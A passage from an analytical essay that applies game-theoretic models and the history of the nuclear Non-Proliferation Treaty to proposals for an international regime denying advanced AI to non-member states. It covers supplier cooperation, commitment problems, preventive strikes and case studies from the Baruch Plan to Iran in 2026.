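In these models, a harsher sanction for staying out of the treaty also requires a harsher penalty for cheating. The sanction pushes reluctant states to join, and they are the members most tempted to cheat. The treaty drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and its colleagues, which would cut non-members off from AI chips, would probably have this problem. Some governments would sign to keep their supply of chips, and inspectors would have to watch them more closely than other members.

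Pauly (2021) argues in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the civilian uses of nuclear technology make it easier to bring a state back into compliance after it is caught cheating, because its government can deny that it ever broke the rules and avoid humiliation at home. AI also has many civilian uses, so a government could easily claim that a suspicious training run was for medical research. That excuse would help the state return to compliance quietly, but it would also make cheating harder to prove. A rule that presumed illicit intent behind every unauthorised run would remove this way to save face.

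### A technology whose value rises by degrees

A nearly complete nuclear weapons programme gives a government some bargaining power but no bomb, whereas an AI model somewhat worse than the best can still write software, guide drones and help run a tax office.

Suppose the state in the first example can instead build a weaker system worth 60. Its chance of success is higher, at 0.9, and the cost is only 10. Expected penalties are 5, since a smaller project is harder to detect and the leaders care less about it. Building the weaker system is then worth 54 − 10 − 5 = 39. Accepting is worth 29 at the old level of trust and 35 if the state is certain that the benefits will arrive, so assurances alone cannot persuade it to accept. At the old level of trust, the leaders would have to raise the benefits from 30 to 42.5 or triple the expected penalties from 5 to 15.

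I think this is the most important difference between the two technologies for the purposes of denial.

 

Better methods raise q and lower c every year for any fixed level of capability, so the weaker system becomes easier to build even if nobody sells the state anything. The system's value to the state may also fall as the leaders move further ahead, depending on what the state wants it for. A model that diagnoses tuberculosis is just as useful after someone else builds a better one, but a model for fighting a neighbour may become less useful.

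The leaders could respond by banning only the best systems. The state could then build the weaker system without penalties, for a gain of 44. Its rivals' restraint would add 5 in security, for a total of 49 even without any payment from the leaders. That is far more than the 20 it could expect from trying for the best system, so a narrow ban would be fairly easy to accept. But it might not make anyone safer, because the permitted system might already be dangerous, and the chips and engineers behind it would make it easier to build a banned one.

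It would also be hard to keep a ban narrow. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to regulate training runs above a threshold, with suggested thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Many of the proposals include periodic revision, which would usually mean lowering the threshold as methods improve. One has a review at least once a year, and another has a revision as often as every couple of months. A state that built a data centre under the original threshold might later be barred from using its full capacity, and a government that foresaw this would trust the bargain less from the start.

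### Whether suppliers would keep withholding

All of this assumes that refusing the ban is costly. If even one supplier sells to an excluded state, that state's chance of success rises and its costs fall. Verdier sets this problem aside by treating the nuclear powers as a single player. The model assumes that repeated dealings hold them together, but it doesn't include those dealings. A small game shows what they would have to achieve.

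Two suppliers each decide every year whether to sell advanced AI to excluded states or withhold it. If only one sells, it gets the revenue and influence, while the other bears the risks of another state having advanced AI and gets nothing in return.

| | Supplier B withholds | Supplier B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier A withholds** | 10 each | A gets 4, B gets 14 |
| **Supplier A sells** | A gets 14, B gets 4 | 7 each |

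If they play only once, each does better by selling whatever the other does, since 14 beats 10 and 7 beats 4. Both end up with 7 when they could have had 10. Repetition can change this, because a supplier that sells today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. Suppose each threatens to sell forever once the other has sold. Let the discount factor δ be the value today of one unit of payoff next year, so that a patient supplier has a δ close to 1. Withholding is at least as good as selling if

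10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 7δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 14 − 7δ, so δ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57.

The threshold of 4/7 assumes that each supplier notices a sale within a year. If a secret sale goes unnoticed for two years, δ must be at least the square root of 4/7, about 0.76. The discount factor also has to include the chance that the game ends. A supplier with a discount factor of 0.9 would normally cooperate, but if it thought there was a 40 per cent chance each year that someone would win the AI race outright, its effective discount factor would fall to 0.54, and it would sell.

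Lagging suppliers are a worse problem. If a company or country that is behind gets only 6 when everyone withholds, it prefers the 7 it would get after cooperation collapsed, so it would not keep cooperating however patient it was. Some rivals of the leading companies also publish their models' weights, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The suppliers in the game, by contrast, could in principle forgive a sale and start withholding again.

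Denying states a technology is harder when more suppliers sell it. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) argues that nuclear suppliers compete for market share, so buyers can play them off against each other for better prices and looser conditions. The great powers try to prevent this by limiting what suppliers may sell. In Gheorghe's theory, they succeed most often when one power is dominant and least often when there are several, and intense rivalry makes success less likely. The argument may fit AI chips less well during a shortage, when a seller can turn one customer away and sell the same chips to another.

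### Collusion between the superpowers

The supplier game explains why two rivals might both withhold a technology, but it leaves out punishment of states that try to build it themselves. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) includes this enforcement in a model of the NPT. Some scholars had seen the NPT as a grand bargain that most states accepted willingly, and others as a cartel of nuclear powers. Coe and Vaynman argue that the two views have to be combined. They argue that the superpowers had to collude to coerce the states that would not comply, but that this was feasible only because most states complied voluntarily.

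Suppose 40 states could build advanced AI systems within a decade, coercing one of them takes 5 units of resources, and the two leading powers will commit 30 units between them. They can then coerce six states. If ten refuse to join, four will escape coercion. Their neighbours then lose some of the security they had expected from joining, and a few of them may refuse as well. The weaker system in the earlier example is therefore a serious problem for the whole regime, because if many states would rather build one than accept the best available offer, the leading powers could not coerce them all.

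The superpowers also had to trust each other to some extent. *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), a set of reviews by historians and political scientists, describes collusion as a way for each superpower to share the burden of enforcement and avoid exploitation by the other. Coe and Vaynman trace this collusion to the superpowers' early experience of nuclear proliferation, which had disrupted their alliances. They tested the theory on data about how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the NPT, found support for its predictions, and concluded that the regime had substantially reduced proliferation.

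Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who contributed to the same reviews, thinks this explanation neglects the wider Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet worries about West Germany and to the strategic parity that pushed both superpowers to accept the status quo. If he is right, the superpowers colluded after they had begun to settle their differences. That would be discouraging for AI, where the United States and China are still competing for the lead.

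In *The Great Game*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model two dominant powers that sell important inputs to the rest of the world. When their products are close substitutes, each tries to contain the other and presses third countries to stop buying from it, because a stronger rival would give those countries a better alternative. The two powers accommodate each other when they care mainly about profit. As Chinese models and chips become better substitutes for American ones, the two governments may find it harder to cooperate in excluding other states, and those states will have a better chance of finding a patron.

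The nuclear regime may be losing some of this support. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that competition among the great powers is eroding a system that their cooperation once sustained. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) argues that US nonproliferation policy is becoming less effective.

### The rush before a cut-off date

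A regime that treats existing holders better than newcomers gives other states a reason to become holders before it starts. In the first example, building was worth 20 after expected penalties of 10, and accepting was worth 29. If a state could escape the penalties by succeeding before a cut-off date, building would be worth 30, slightly more than accepting, and the benefits of membership would add to that. A crash programme would cost more and fail more often, so mostly states that were already close would be tempted to try one. States would also have a reason to buy inputs early, as companies did when they stockpiled AI chips before US restrictions took effect.

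The NPT avoided a race to qualify before its cut-off date because that date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature. An AI treaty could also use a past date, but governments that expected a treaty might start racing years before anyone chose the date.

States may also delay a deal to get a better offer. Bas and Coe (2018) model negotiations with a state that is pursuing nuclear weapons, and find that a deal is most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the other side thinks it is near success. The late deal is backed by a stronger threat, of immediate conflict instead of sanctions, but it must also be more generous. A state that expects the generous offer will refuse the early one and keep building. So if the leaders became known for making generous offers at the last moment, more states would try to reach that point.

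### Promises to share later

More fundamentally, accepting the leaders' promise of benefits weakens the state's ability to hold them to it. Suppose the state in the first example accepts the ban, its engineers leave for jobs abroad, and its chance of building advanced AI falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Restarting the programme would then be worth 20 − 20 − 10 = −10. If the leaders stop sending the benefits, staying in the agreement is still worth 5, because the state's rivals are holding back. The state will therefore stay, and the leaders have no need to provide the benefits. A government that works this out beforehand will put p very low.

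Economists call this a commitment problem. Goodwill at signing doesn't solve it, because a later government may think differently. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Iran kept to the deal at first, then reduced its compliance as the sanctions tightened. Kaplow (2014) finds strong evidence in data on violations of the nuclear regime that compliance depends on the regime's track record. A new AI regime would have no record of its own, so states might judge it by how its leading members had kept other agreements.

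Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work suggesting that guarantees to redistribute the benefits of AI can persuade some weaker states to drop out of the race, though security guarantees may be needed as well. But the value of a guarantee depends on how well it can be enforced. The leading states could deliver the benefits in advance, as chips or model weights, but these would also help the weaker state build its own AI. They could also let the weaker state keep enough capacity to restart its program if they broke their word. That would give it some leverage, but it would also leave it permanently able to re-enter the race.

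In the model from *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (2012), a government that wants to stop others from arming is more willing to pay them when it can verify what they are doing. Inspection gives the leading states more confidence in the excluded state, but it does nothing to make the leading states keep paying.

### Attack on a state about to cross the line

Penalties for building could include war. In an earlier model by Bas and Coe (2016), one state works on nuclear weapons while another has imperfect information about its progress. If they make no deal, the second state attacks when success seems imminent. It sometimes misjudges the timing, and either waits too long and faces a nuclear-armed state or attacks a programme that was further from success than it seemed.

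A state that attacks to stop a rival from succeeding can easily attack by mistake. Suppose it would lose 100 if the rival succeeded and 30 if it attacked. It would then expect to gain from attacking once it thought the chance of imminent success was above 30 per cent. At that threshold, seven strikes in ten would hit a state that was not about to succeed.

This would probably be more dangerous with AI. A strike can destroy a data centre, but it can't eliminate a model that has already been trained and copied elsewhere. That gives the attacker a reason to strike early, when its information is worst. AI also improves gradually, so two governments could honestly disagree about whether one of them was near the line. A hedging state would be especially exposed to attack, because it intends to stay just short of the line and outsiders may not believe that it will.

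On the other hand, one more state with the capability may matter less to the leaders than the first few did. If its success would lower their payoff by only 20, a strike that lowers it by 30 would leave them worse off. The leaders would then be most tempted to attack the states whose success would change the balance of power, many of which could strike back.

### How denial could help the states it excludes

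Denial could still be good for excluded states if it spared them an arms race with their neighbours. Verdier models rivalries between pairs of neighbours this way. Suppose arming costs 10 and a state that arms alone takes 30 from its neighbour, for a net gain of 20. If both arm, the advantages cancel out and each ends up 10 worse off. Each still arms, because arming is better whatever the other does. An outside power that stopped both would leave each 10 better off without paying either.

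The strongest reason to think that excluded states might accept denial willingly is that it would also stop their rivals, and some nuclear history supports this. Sweden's prime minister told the United States in 1963 that his country's restraint would depend on whether West Germany acquired the bomb. Reviewing Coe and Vaynman's work, the historian Hal Brands notes that restraint depends heavily on states expecting the great powers to stop their peers too. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise think that an arms race among minor powers would not improve their security and would probably harm it.

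But AI is useful for much more than gaining an advantage over a neighbour. Suppose it also brings each state 25 in better medicine and higher productivity. If both build, each ends up 15 ahead after subtracting its losses from the race, so a ban on both would leave each 15 worse off. The leaders would have to give each excluded state at least 15 in benefits for it to break even, and the commitment problem makes it hard for them to promise this convincingly.

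The argument also fails for a state whose main rival is inside the club. A deal between the United States and China would hold back Pakistan's AI as well as India's, which might suit India, but it would not restrict China's. If India worried more about China than about Pakistan, the security term in its acceptance condition could be negative, and it would then need compensation for the loss of security as well as for the benefits it was giving up.

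## The nuclear record, country by country

Governments have been making choices like these about nuclear weapons since 1945, and their decisions provide a check on the models. The United States first tried to stop the bomb from spreading in 1946, when no other country had it, by offering to put the technology under international control.

### The plan that failed in 1946

Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented the American offer to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He took most of it, including the international authority over nuclear materials, from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The report had omitted enforcement to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could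 veto.

The order of the steps was just as contentious. As the Carnegie Endowment describes the plan, the United States would eliminate its stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. Until then, the Soviet Union would have had to accept controls while the United States kept the only arsenal. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and adding measures to enforce the ban later. He also refused to give up the veto.

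In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. A scientist advising the Soviet delegation warned that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Stalin soon approved a call for permanent inspection bodies, but wanted them placed under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. On 31 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

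A fairer order of steps would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Washington considered no concessions on the overall proposal, because it relied on its bombs to offset the Soviet army in Europe. Forty years later, Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Still, the American sequence gave the Soviet government, which already wanted to refuse, a respectable reason to do so. An AI plan in which the leading states accepted limits only after everyone else had stopped would give other states that wanted to refuse the same reason.

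### Forecasts of a world with many nuclear states

In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before 1950 and would most likely have one by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one within months. After that, forecasters tended to overestimate how far nuclear weapons would spread. The scholar Moeed Yusuf reviewed predictions made between 1949 and 1964 and found that the great majority treated further spread as inevitable, as Robichaud recounts in Asterisk. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make its own atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation.

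The best-known warning is from President Kennedy, who told reporters on 21 March 1963 that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He feared that a president in the 1970s would face "a world in which 15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and made the forecast conditional on failing to get one, so he made it partly to help prevent that outcome.

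Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and Robichaud also counts about two dozen that keep some ability to build them as a hedge. Kennedy's figure was therefore roughly right for the number of states that could build a bomb, but far too high for the number that would. The gap between being able to build and building would be narrower with AI, because a state that has the chips, engineers and methods needs only a training run to produce the model.

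A month before the news conference, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a secret list of eight states that might acquire the bomb by 1973. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built one. None of them had an American defence commitment. Australia, Japan and West Germany, which did have one, never built the bomb. Neither did Sweden, which was neutral but was watching what West Germany would do. Eight countries are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern gives some reason to look at alliances as well as the treaty.

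### How a weak treaty became a stricter one

The NPT was a weak obstacle when it opened for signature in 1968. France and China stayed out until 1992. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also declined to join, and some had active weapons programmes. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier".

In May 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The CIA had expected only one country to develop nuclear weapons between 1966 and 1976, but within a year of the test it listed ten that might. After the test, exporters drew up a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. They also formed the London Club, later the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. Membership of the NPT rose from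 46 countries to 91 by 1975.

These measures made it harder to buy the means of building a bomb, but did little to stop a treaty member from developing them secretly at home. Under a basic safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear materials and facilities, and inspectors check what it has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member that had appeared to comply with the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which entitles inspectors to more information and quicker access. The protocol is voluntary, and about 140 states have brought it into force.

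Robichaud finds this history encouraging because it suggests that weak first rules for AI are no reason to despair, but that may be too hopeful. Exporters and inspectors closed each gap only after a state had used it, and nearly thirty years passed between the treaty and the protocol. These delays were tolerable because a new nuclear state appeared only about once a decade. If AI methods improve threefold every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, many states could exploit a gap before anyone had agreed on how to close it.

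### Restraint under a guarantee

West Germany had the industry to build a bomb and an obvious reason to want one, with Soviet forces across its border. In October 1954 its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, promised not to manufacture nuclear weapons on German soil, as part of the bargain that let his country rearm and join NATO the following year. He still had some interest in them, and in 1957 and 1958 his government discussed joint nuclear work with France and Italy, until Charles de Gaulle ended the talks.

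Washington looked for a substitute that would satisfy the Germans. At his 1963 news conference, Kennedy described talks on a NATO nuclear force, which would have put American missiles on ships with crews from several allies. He said the United States did not need this force for its own security and was proposing it to meet a need the Europeans had raised. The project collapsed, partly because Moscow strongly objected to any German share in controlling nuclear weapons. West Germany instead got a permanent seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where the allies discuss how the alliance might use its weapons.

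West Germany disliked the NPT. Adenauer, by then retired, likened the draft to the Morgenthau Plan, a wartime American scheme to strip Germany of its heavy industry. West Germany nevertheless signed the treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975. A government can evidently accept an unequal treaty it resents if it already has protection and some say in how its protector behaves.

South Korea's restraint owed more to threats. Park Chung-hee, its military ruler, began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s because he doubted the American security guarantee. The United States had told its Asian allies to do more for their own defence and had withdrawn about 20,000 troops from the country. To obtain plutonium, Park's government arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant that would extract it from spent reactor fuel. American officials threatened to block the financing of a nuclear power station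 and warned that the alliance was at risk. Seoul ratified the NPT in April 1975 and gave up the French plant early in 1976, because Park still needed American protection.

South Koreans are still debating whether to have their own nuclear weapons. In August 2026, Gallup Korea found 65 per cent in favour and 30 per cent against (The Korea Times, *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament*, 2026). Most supporters of both main parties were in favour. Fear of war explains only part of this, because 58 per cent of those who saw no risk of North Korea starting one still wanted the weapons.

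American promises seem to affect South Korean opinion on nuclear armament. Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat* (2026) reports surveys for the East Asia Institute in which support fell from 69.6 per cent in 2022 to 58.5 per cent in 2023. Between those surveys, the American and South Korean presidents issued the Washington Declaration, which strengthened US protection against the North. But support rose to 71.4 per cent a year later, as North Korea drew closer to Russia, and was 69.1 per cent in July 2026. If the declaration caused the drop, its effect wore off within about a year.

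South Korea's government has repeatedly said it does not intend to build nuclear weapons, citing the threat of sanctions, according to *民调：逾60%韩国人支持韩国拥有核武器* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In May 2026 the government did announce a plan for at least three nuclear-powered submarines, which would run on low-enriched uranium. The public in the United States, South Korea's protector, makes a similar distinction. In a survey described in The Korea Daily's *US poll on South Korea* (2026), 58 per cent of Americans supported the submarines, while 71 per cent opposed a South Korean bomb.

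### Refusal

India had no nuclear-armed ally committed to defending it. It lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear bomb two years later. Indian diplomats sounded out the other nuclear powers about a security guarantee but got nothing they considered firm. India then refused to sign the NPT, objecting that the treaty barred other states from acquiring nuclear weapons while letting the existing nuclear powers keep theirs.

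Denial did India considerable harm but did not persuade it to give up nuclear weapons. After the 1974 test, Canada ended nuclear cooperation, and a 1978 US law cut off reactor fuel to states that would not accept inspection of all their facilities. India tested again in May 1998. The United States imposed sanctions but lifted most of them within about three years, as it came to see India as a counterweight to China. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporters had founded in response to India's first test, exempted India from its main rule. This opened civilian nuclear trade to India 34 years after that test, without requiring it to give up its weapons.

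Pakistan started its programme in 1972, weeks after losing a war to India and with it the territory that became Bangladesh. Its prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had said that his people would "eat grass or leaves" if necessary to get a bomb. American pressure led France to drop plans to supply a reprocessing plant. Pakistan turned to enriching uranium instead, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

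The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 over its uranium enrichment. That December, Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan as a route for supplying the Afghan resistance. American aid resumed in 1981 while the enrichment continued. The United States stopped aid again in 1990, after the Soviet army had withdrawn. By then Pakistan could probably have assembled a nuclear weapon. It tested several in May 1998, about two weeks after India did.

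Khan's network went on to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A state that acquires a technology despite a ban becomes a new supplier, and it has little reason to uphold rules meant to exclude it. Models of the supplier's side tend to understate this risk.

### Joining and cheating

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969 and let inspectors visit its declared facilities. In June 1981 Israel bombed a reactor near Baghdad that it believed was part of a weapons programme. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium, mostly at undeclared sites. The inspectors kept returning to the declared buildings and did not find the programme. It was discovered only because Iraq invaded Kuwait, lost the war that followed, and had to admit UN teams with much wider powers, who then destroyed it.

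In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, wrongly claiming that it had revived its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. Saddam Hussein's government denied this, and its denials were largely true, but few people believed them because it had cheated before and had obstructed inspectors since. Bas and Coe's model predicts mistaken attacks of this kind, and this one happened despite twelve years of inspections and intelligence.

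North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 at Soviet urging, hoping to get Soviet power reactors. It did not let the IAEA carry out full inspections until 1992, and the inspectors soon found that it had extracted more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993 it announced that it would withdraw from the treaty, but it suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. Under an October 1994 agreement, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs.

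The freeze lasted eight years. Deliveries ran late, the reactors were never finished, and in 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium. The country left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a weapon in October 2006. Each side could accuse the other of breaking the agreement first. UN sanctions have since made North Korea poorer but have not disarmed it.

### Strikes on a treaty member

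Iran is still in the NPT and denies that it wants a bomb, though Robichaud writes that it once ran a secret weapons programme. In June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, and the defunct 2015 deal capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent. IAEA inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

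That month Israel and the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan during a twelve-day war. They began a second war on 28 February 2026, and its opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

The strikes seem to have stopped work at the damaged sites. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any of them, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). But inspectors have not been inside those sites since June 2025. They no longer know where the 60 per cent uranium is, which the agency estimates could be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. The Business Times reports that they have also lost track of about 8,600 kilograms of uranium enriched to lower levels. They have never inspected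 an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told them about just before the first war, and do not know exactly where it is, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 for failing to comply with its obligations. Iran replied that inspections could not resume while the American president was publicly threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again. In mid-November Grossi said the agency could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports.

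Some Iranian politicians want to leave the treaty. During the fighting in March 2026, lawmakers introduced a withdrawal bill, which would need approval from parliament and the Guardian Council (The Indian Express, *Iranian politicians push for nuclear treaty exit*, 2026). The spokesman for parliament's national security committee called continued membership "meaningless" because it had not protected Iran from attack (Tehran Times, *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*). In November, a senior member of parliament still called withdrawal a "serious national demand" (Press TV, *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026). Tehran Times and Press TV are Iranian outlets with an interest in making the threat sound real, and Iran has not withdrawn.

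Iran was not an innocent member of the treaty, and its attackers would say they acted because it was so close to a bomb. Other governments may still compare it with North Korea, which left the treaty, tested a weapon, and has not suffered a comparable attack. That comparison makes hedging look like the most dangerous course, and it could push a hedging state either to give up its program or to build a weapon quickly. The loss of track of nearly half a tonne of uranium is a discouraging precedent for AI, since copies of a model would be even harder to trace after a strike.

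### Giving the weapons up

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. Its white minority government had started the programme in the 1970s, when it was increasingly isolated and Cuban troops had arrived in nearby Angola. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States pressured South Africa into abandoning a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and the UN imposed an arms embargo. But South Africa mined and enriched its own uranium, so suppliers had little to withhold.

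South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons after its circumstances changed. Cuba had agreed to withdraw from Angola, the Cold War was ending, and F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, wanted to end his country's isolation. Critics suspect that he also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a government elected by the black majority. He ended the programme in 1989, joined the NPT in 1991, and disclosed the weapons only in 1993. Sanctions probably made isolation more painful, but they had not stopped the government from building the weapons.

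Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, though Moscow kept the codes needed to launch them. Keeping the weapons would have meant taking control of them from Russia, paying to maintain them, and facing Western isolation during an economic collapse. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Ukraine joined the NPT, received reactor fuel and American money, and by 1996 had sent the last warheads to Russia.

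The Budapest Memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. It is unclear whether Ukraine could have made the nuclear weapons it gave up usable, or whether they would have kept Russia out. Even so, any government that gives up a capability in return for a promise will now want to know what happens if the promise fails, and could reasonably ask for written terms.

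### The dispute over disarmament

Many states without nuclear weapons think the nuclear powers have not kept their promise under Article VI to negotiate on disarmament. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The United States and Russia held about 90 per cent of them. The global total is far below that of the Cold War, and the nuclear powers point to the reductions as proof of good faith. Their critics reply that some arsenals are growing again, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian forces, expired in February 2026.

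In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. Brazil has refused to sign the Additional Protocol, arguing that states without nuclear weapons should not take on new duties while those with them put off disarmament. This grievance has made the regime harder to improve, but so far no state has left the NPT over Article VI, perhaps because most members still prefer an unfair treaty to a neighbour with nuclear weapons.

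The members meet about every five years to review the treaty and last agreed on a final document in 2010. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without one. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft to a decision, because he saw no consensus. He called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

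Accounts differ on why the conference failed. The Arms Control Association emphasises a draft paragraph stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats told its reporters that the United States insisted on the paragraph, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, also blames a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Jiji Press's *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) attributes the failure to differences over disarmament.

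Both disputes were real. To get that far, negotiators had already removed a call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on replacing New START and any expression of concern about North Korea, Geo News reports. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still described divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses. The NPT remains in force without an agreed document, but its members increasingly struggle to agree on what they owe one another. An AI treaty with similar promises would need some way to settle that question.

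### Treaty or alliances

Robichaud attributes the limited spread of nuclear weapons to security guarantees, export controls, sanctions and the threat of force, but he thinks a worldwide norm against acquiring the bomb may matter more than any of these. Most of the NPT's 191 signatories see little military or political use for nuclear weapons. Regional treaties helped too. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from the region. Signing let them reassure their neighbours and avoid arms races that none of them wanted.

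*The Perils of Pausing AI*, a 2026 opinion essay in the Washington Free Beacon, argues that most US allies stopped short of the bomb because they expected the United States to defend them, while the NPT did not deter Pakistan and North Korea. It adds that four countries have acquired the bomb since the treaty was ratified. That number has to include Israel, which by Robichaud's account had built a bomb in 1967, before the NPT existed. Pakistan is also an odd example of the treaty failing to deter, since it never joined.

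Even so, the cases above fit the alliance argument fairly well. West Germany and South Korea were among the states most capable of building a bomb, and in both, the American commitment did more than the treaty to prevent one. The historian Jonathan Hunt, whose work Robichaud cites, found that bargains within the alliances helped restrain regional powers, alongside the public bargain of the NPT. But Britain and France built their own weapons while they were NATO members, so a guarantee is not always enough. Sweden gave up its programme without a formal guarantee.

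The norm and the treaty were probably enough for the many countries that had little use for a bomb, and gave them confidence that their neighbours would abstain as well. The few countries with both the ability and a strong motive to build one probably needed guarantees and threats. An AI regime could not count on a large group of states having little use for the technology, so it would have to offer something like a guarantee to far more states than the United States has ever protected.

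A guarantee would also probably work less well for AI. An American promise to retaliate could replace a South Korean bomb because both were meant to deter an attack, but it could not replace a model that improves hospitals or factories. The Washington Free Beacon adds that cyberattacks are already constant, so no sensible leader would give up good defensive tools in the hope that someone else would punish the attacker. This argument is strong for everyday hacking, which allies seldom punish, but weaker for invasion, where a promise of military help might still persuade a state to forgo AI weapons.

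### What depended on fissile material, and what on politics

Several of the regime's successes were possible only because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The United States could stop Park's programme by getting him to cancel one French plant. North Korea's plutonium freeze held for eight years partly because inspectors had only a few buildings to watch. When South Africa disarmed, the IAEA could compare the country's production records with its remaining uranium. Once Ukraine's warheads had reached Russia, nobody had to wonder whether Ukraine had kept copies.

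AI chips have some of the same advantages, but model weights do not. A state that agreed to give up an advanced model could hand over its chips and delete the weights in front of inspectors, who still could not be sure it had kept no other copy. A reversal like South Africa's, the most complete success a nonproliferation regime can have, would therefore be very hard to verify with AI.

The leading states' interests, rather than the nuclear material itself, decided who got away with breaking the rules. American officials knew enough about Pakistan's enrichment to cut off aid in 1979, but resumed it when they needed Pakistan against the Soviet Union. In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its existing lists and guidelines because its leading members wanted India as a partner and a customer. With better tracking of AI chips, the leading states would know which countries were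 breaking a ban, but whether they acted would still depend on what else they wanted from those countries at the time.

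## Statistical studies of why states sought or gave up nuclear weapons

Case histories seldom show which pressure stopped a country from building the bomb. South Korea, for instance, was under pressure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an alliance and threats of sanctions at the same time. Political scientists have tried to separate these causes by pooling data from many countries. Their results help in judging a policy of denial, but they are less certain than the published percentages suggest.

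### How the studies work

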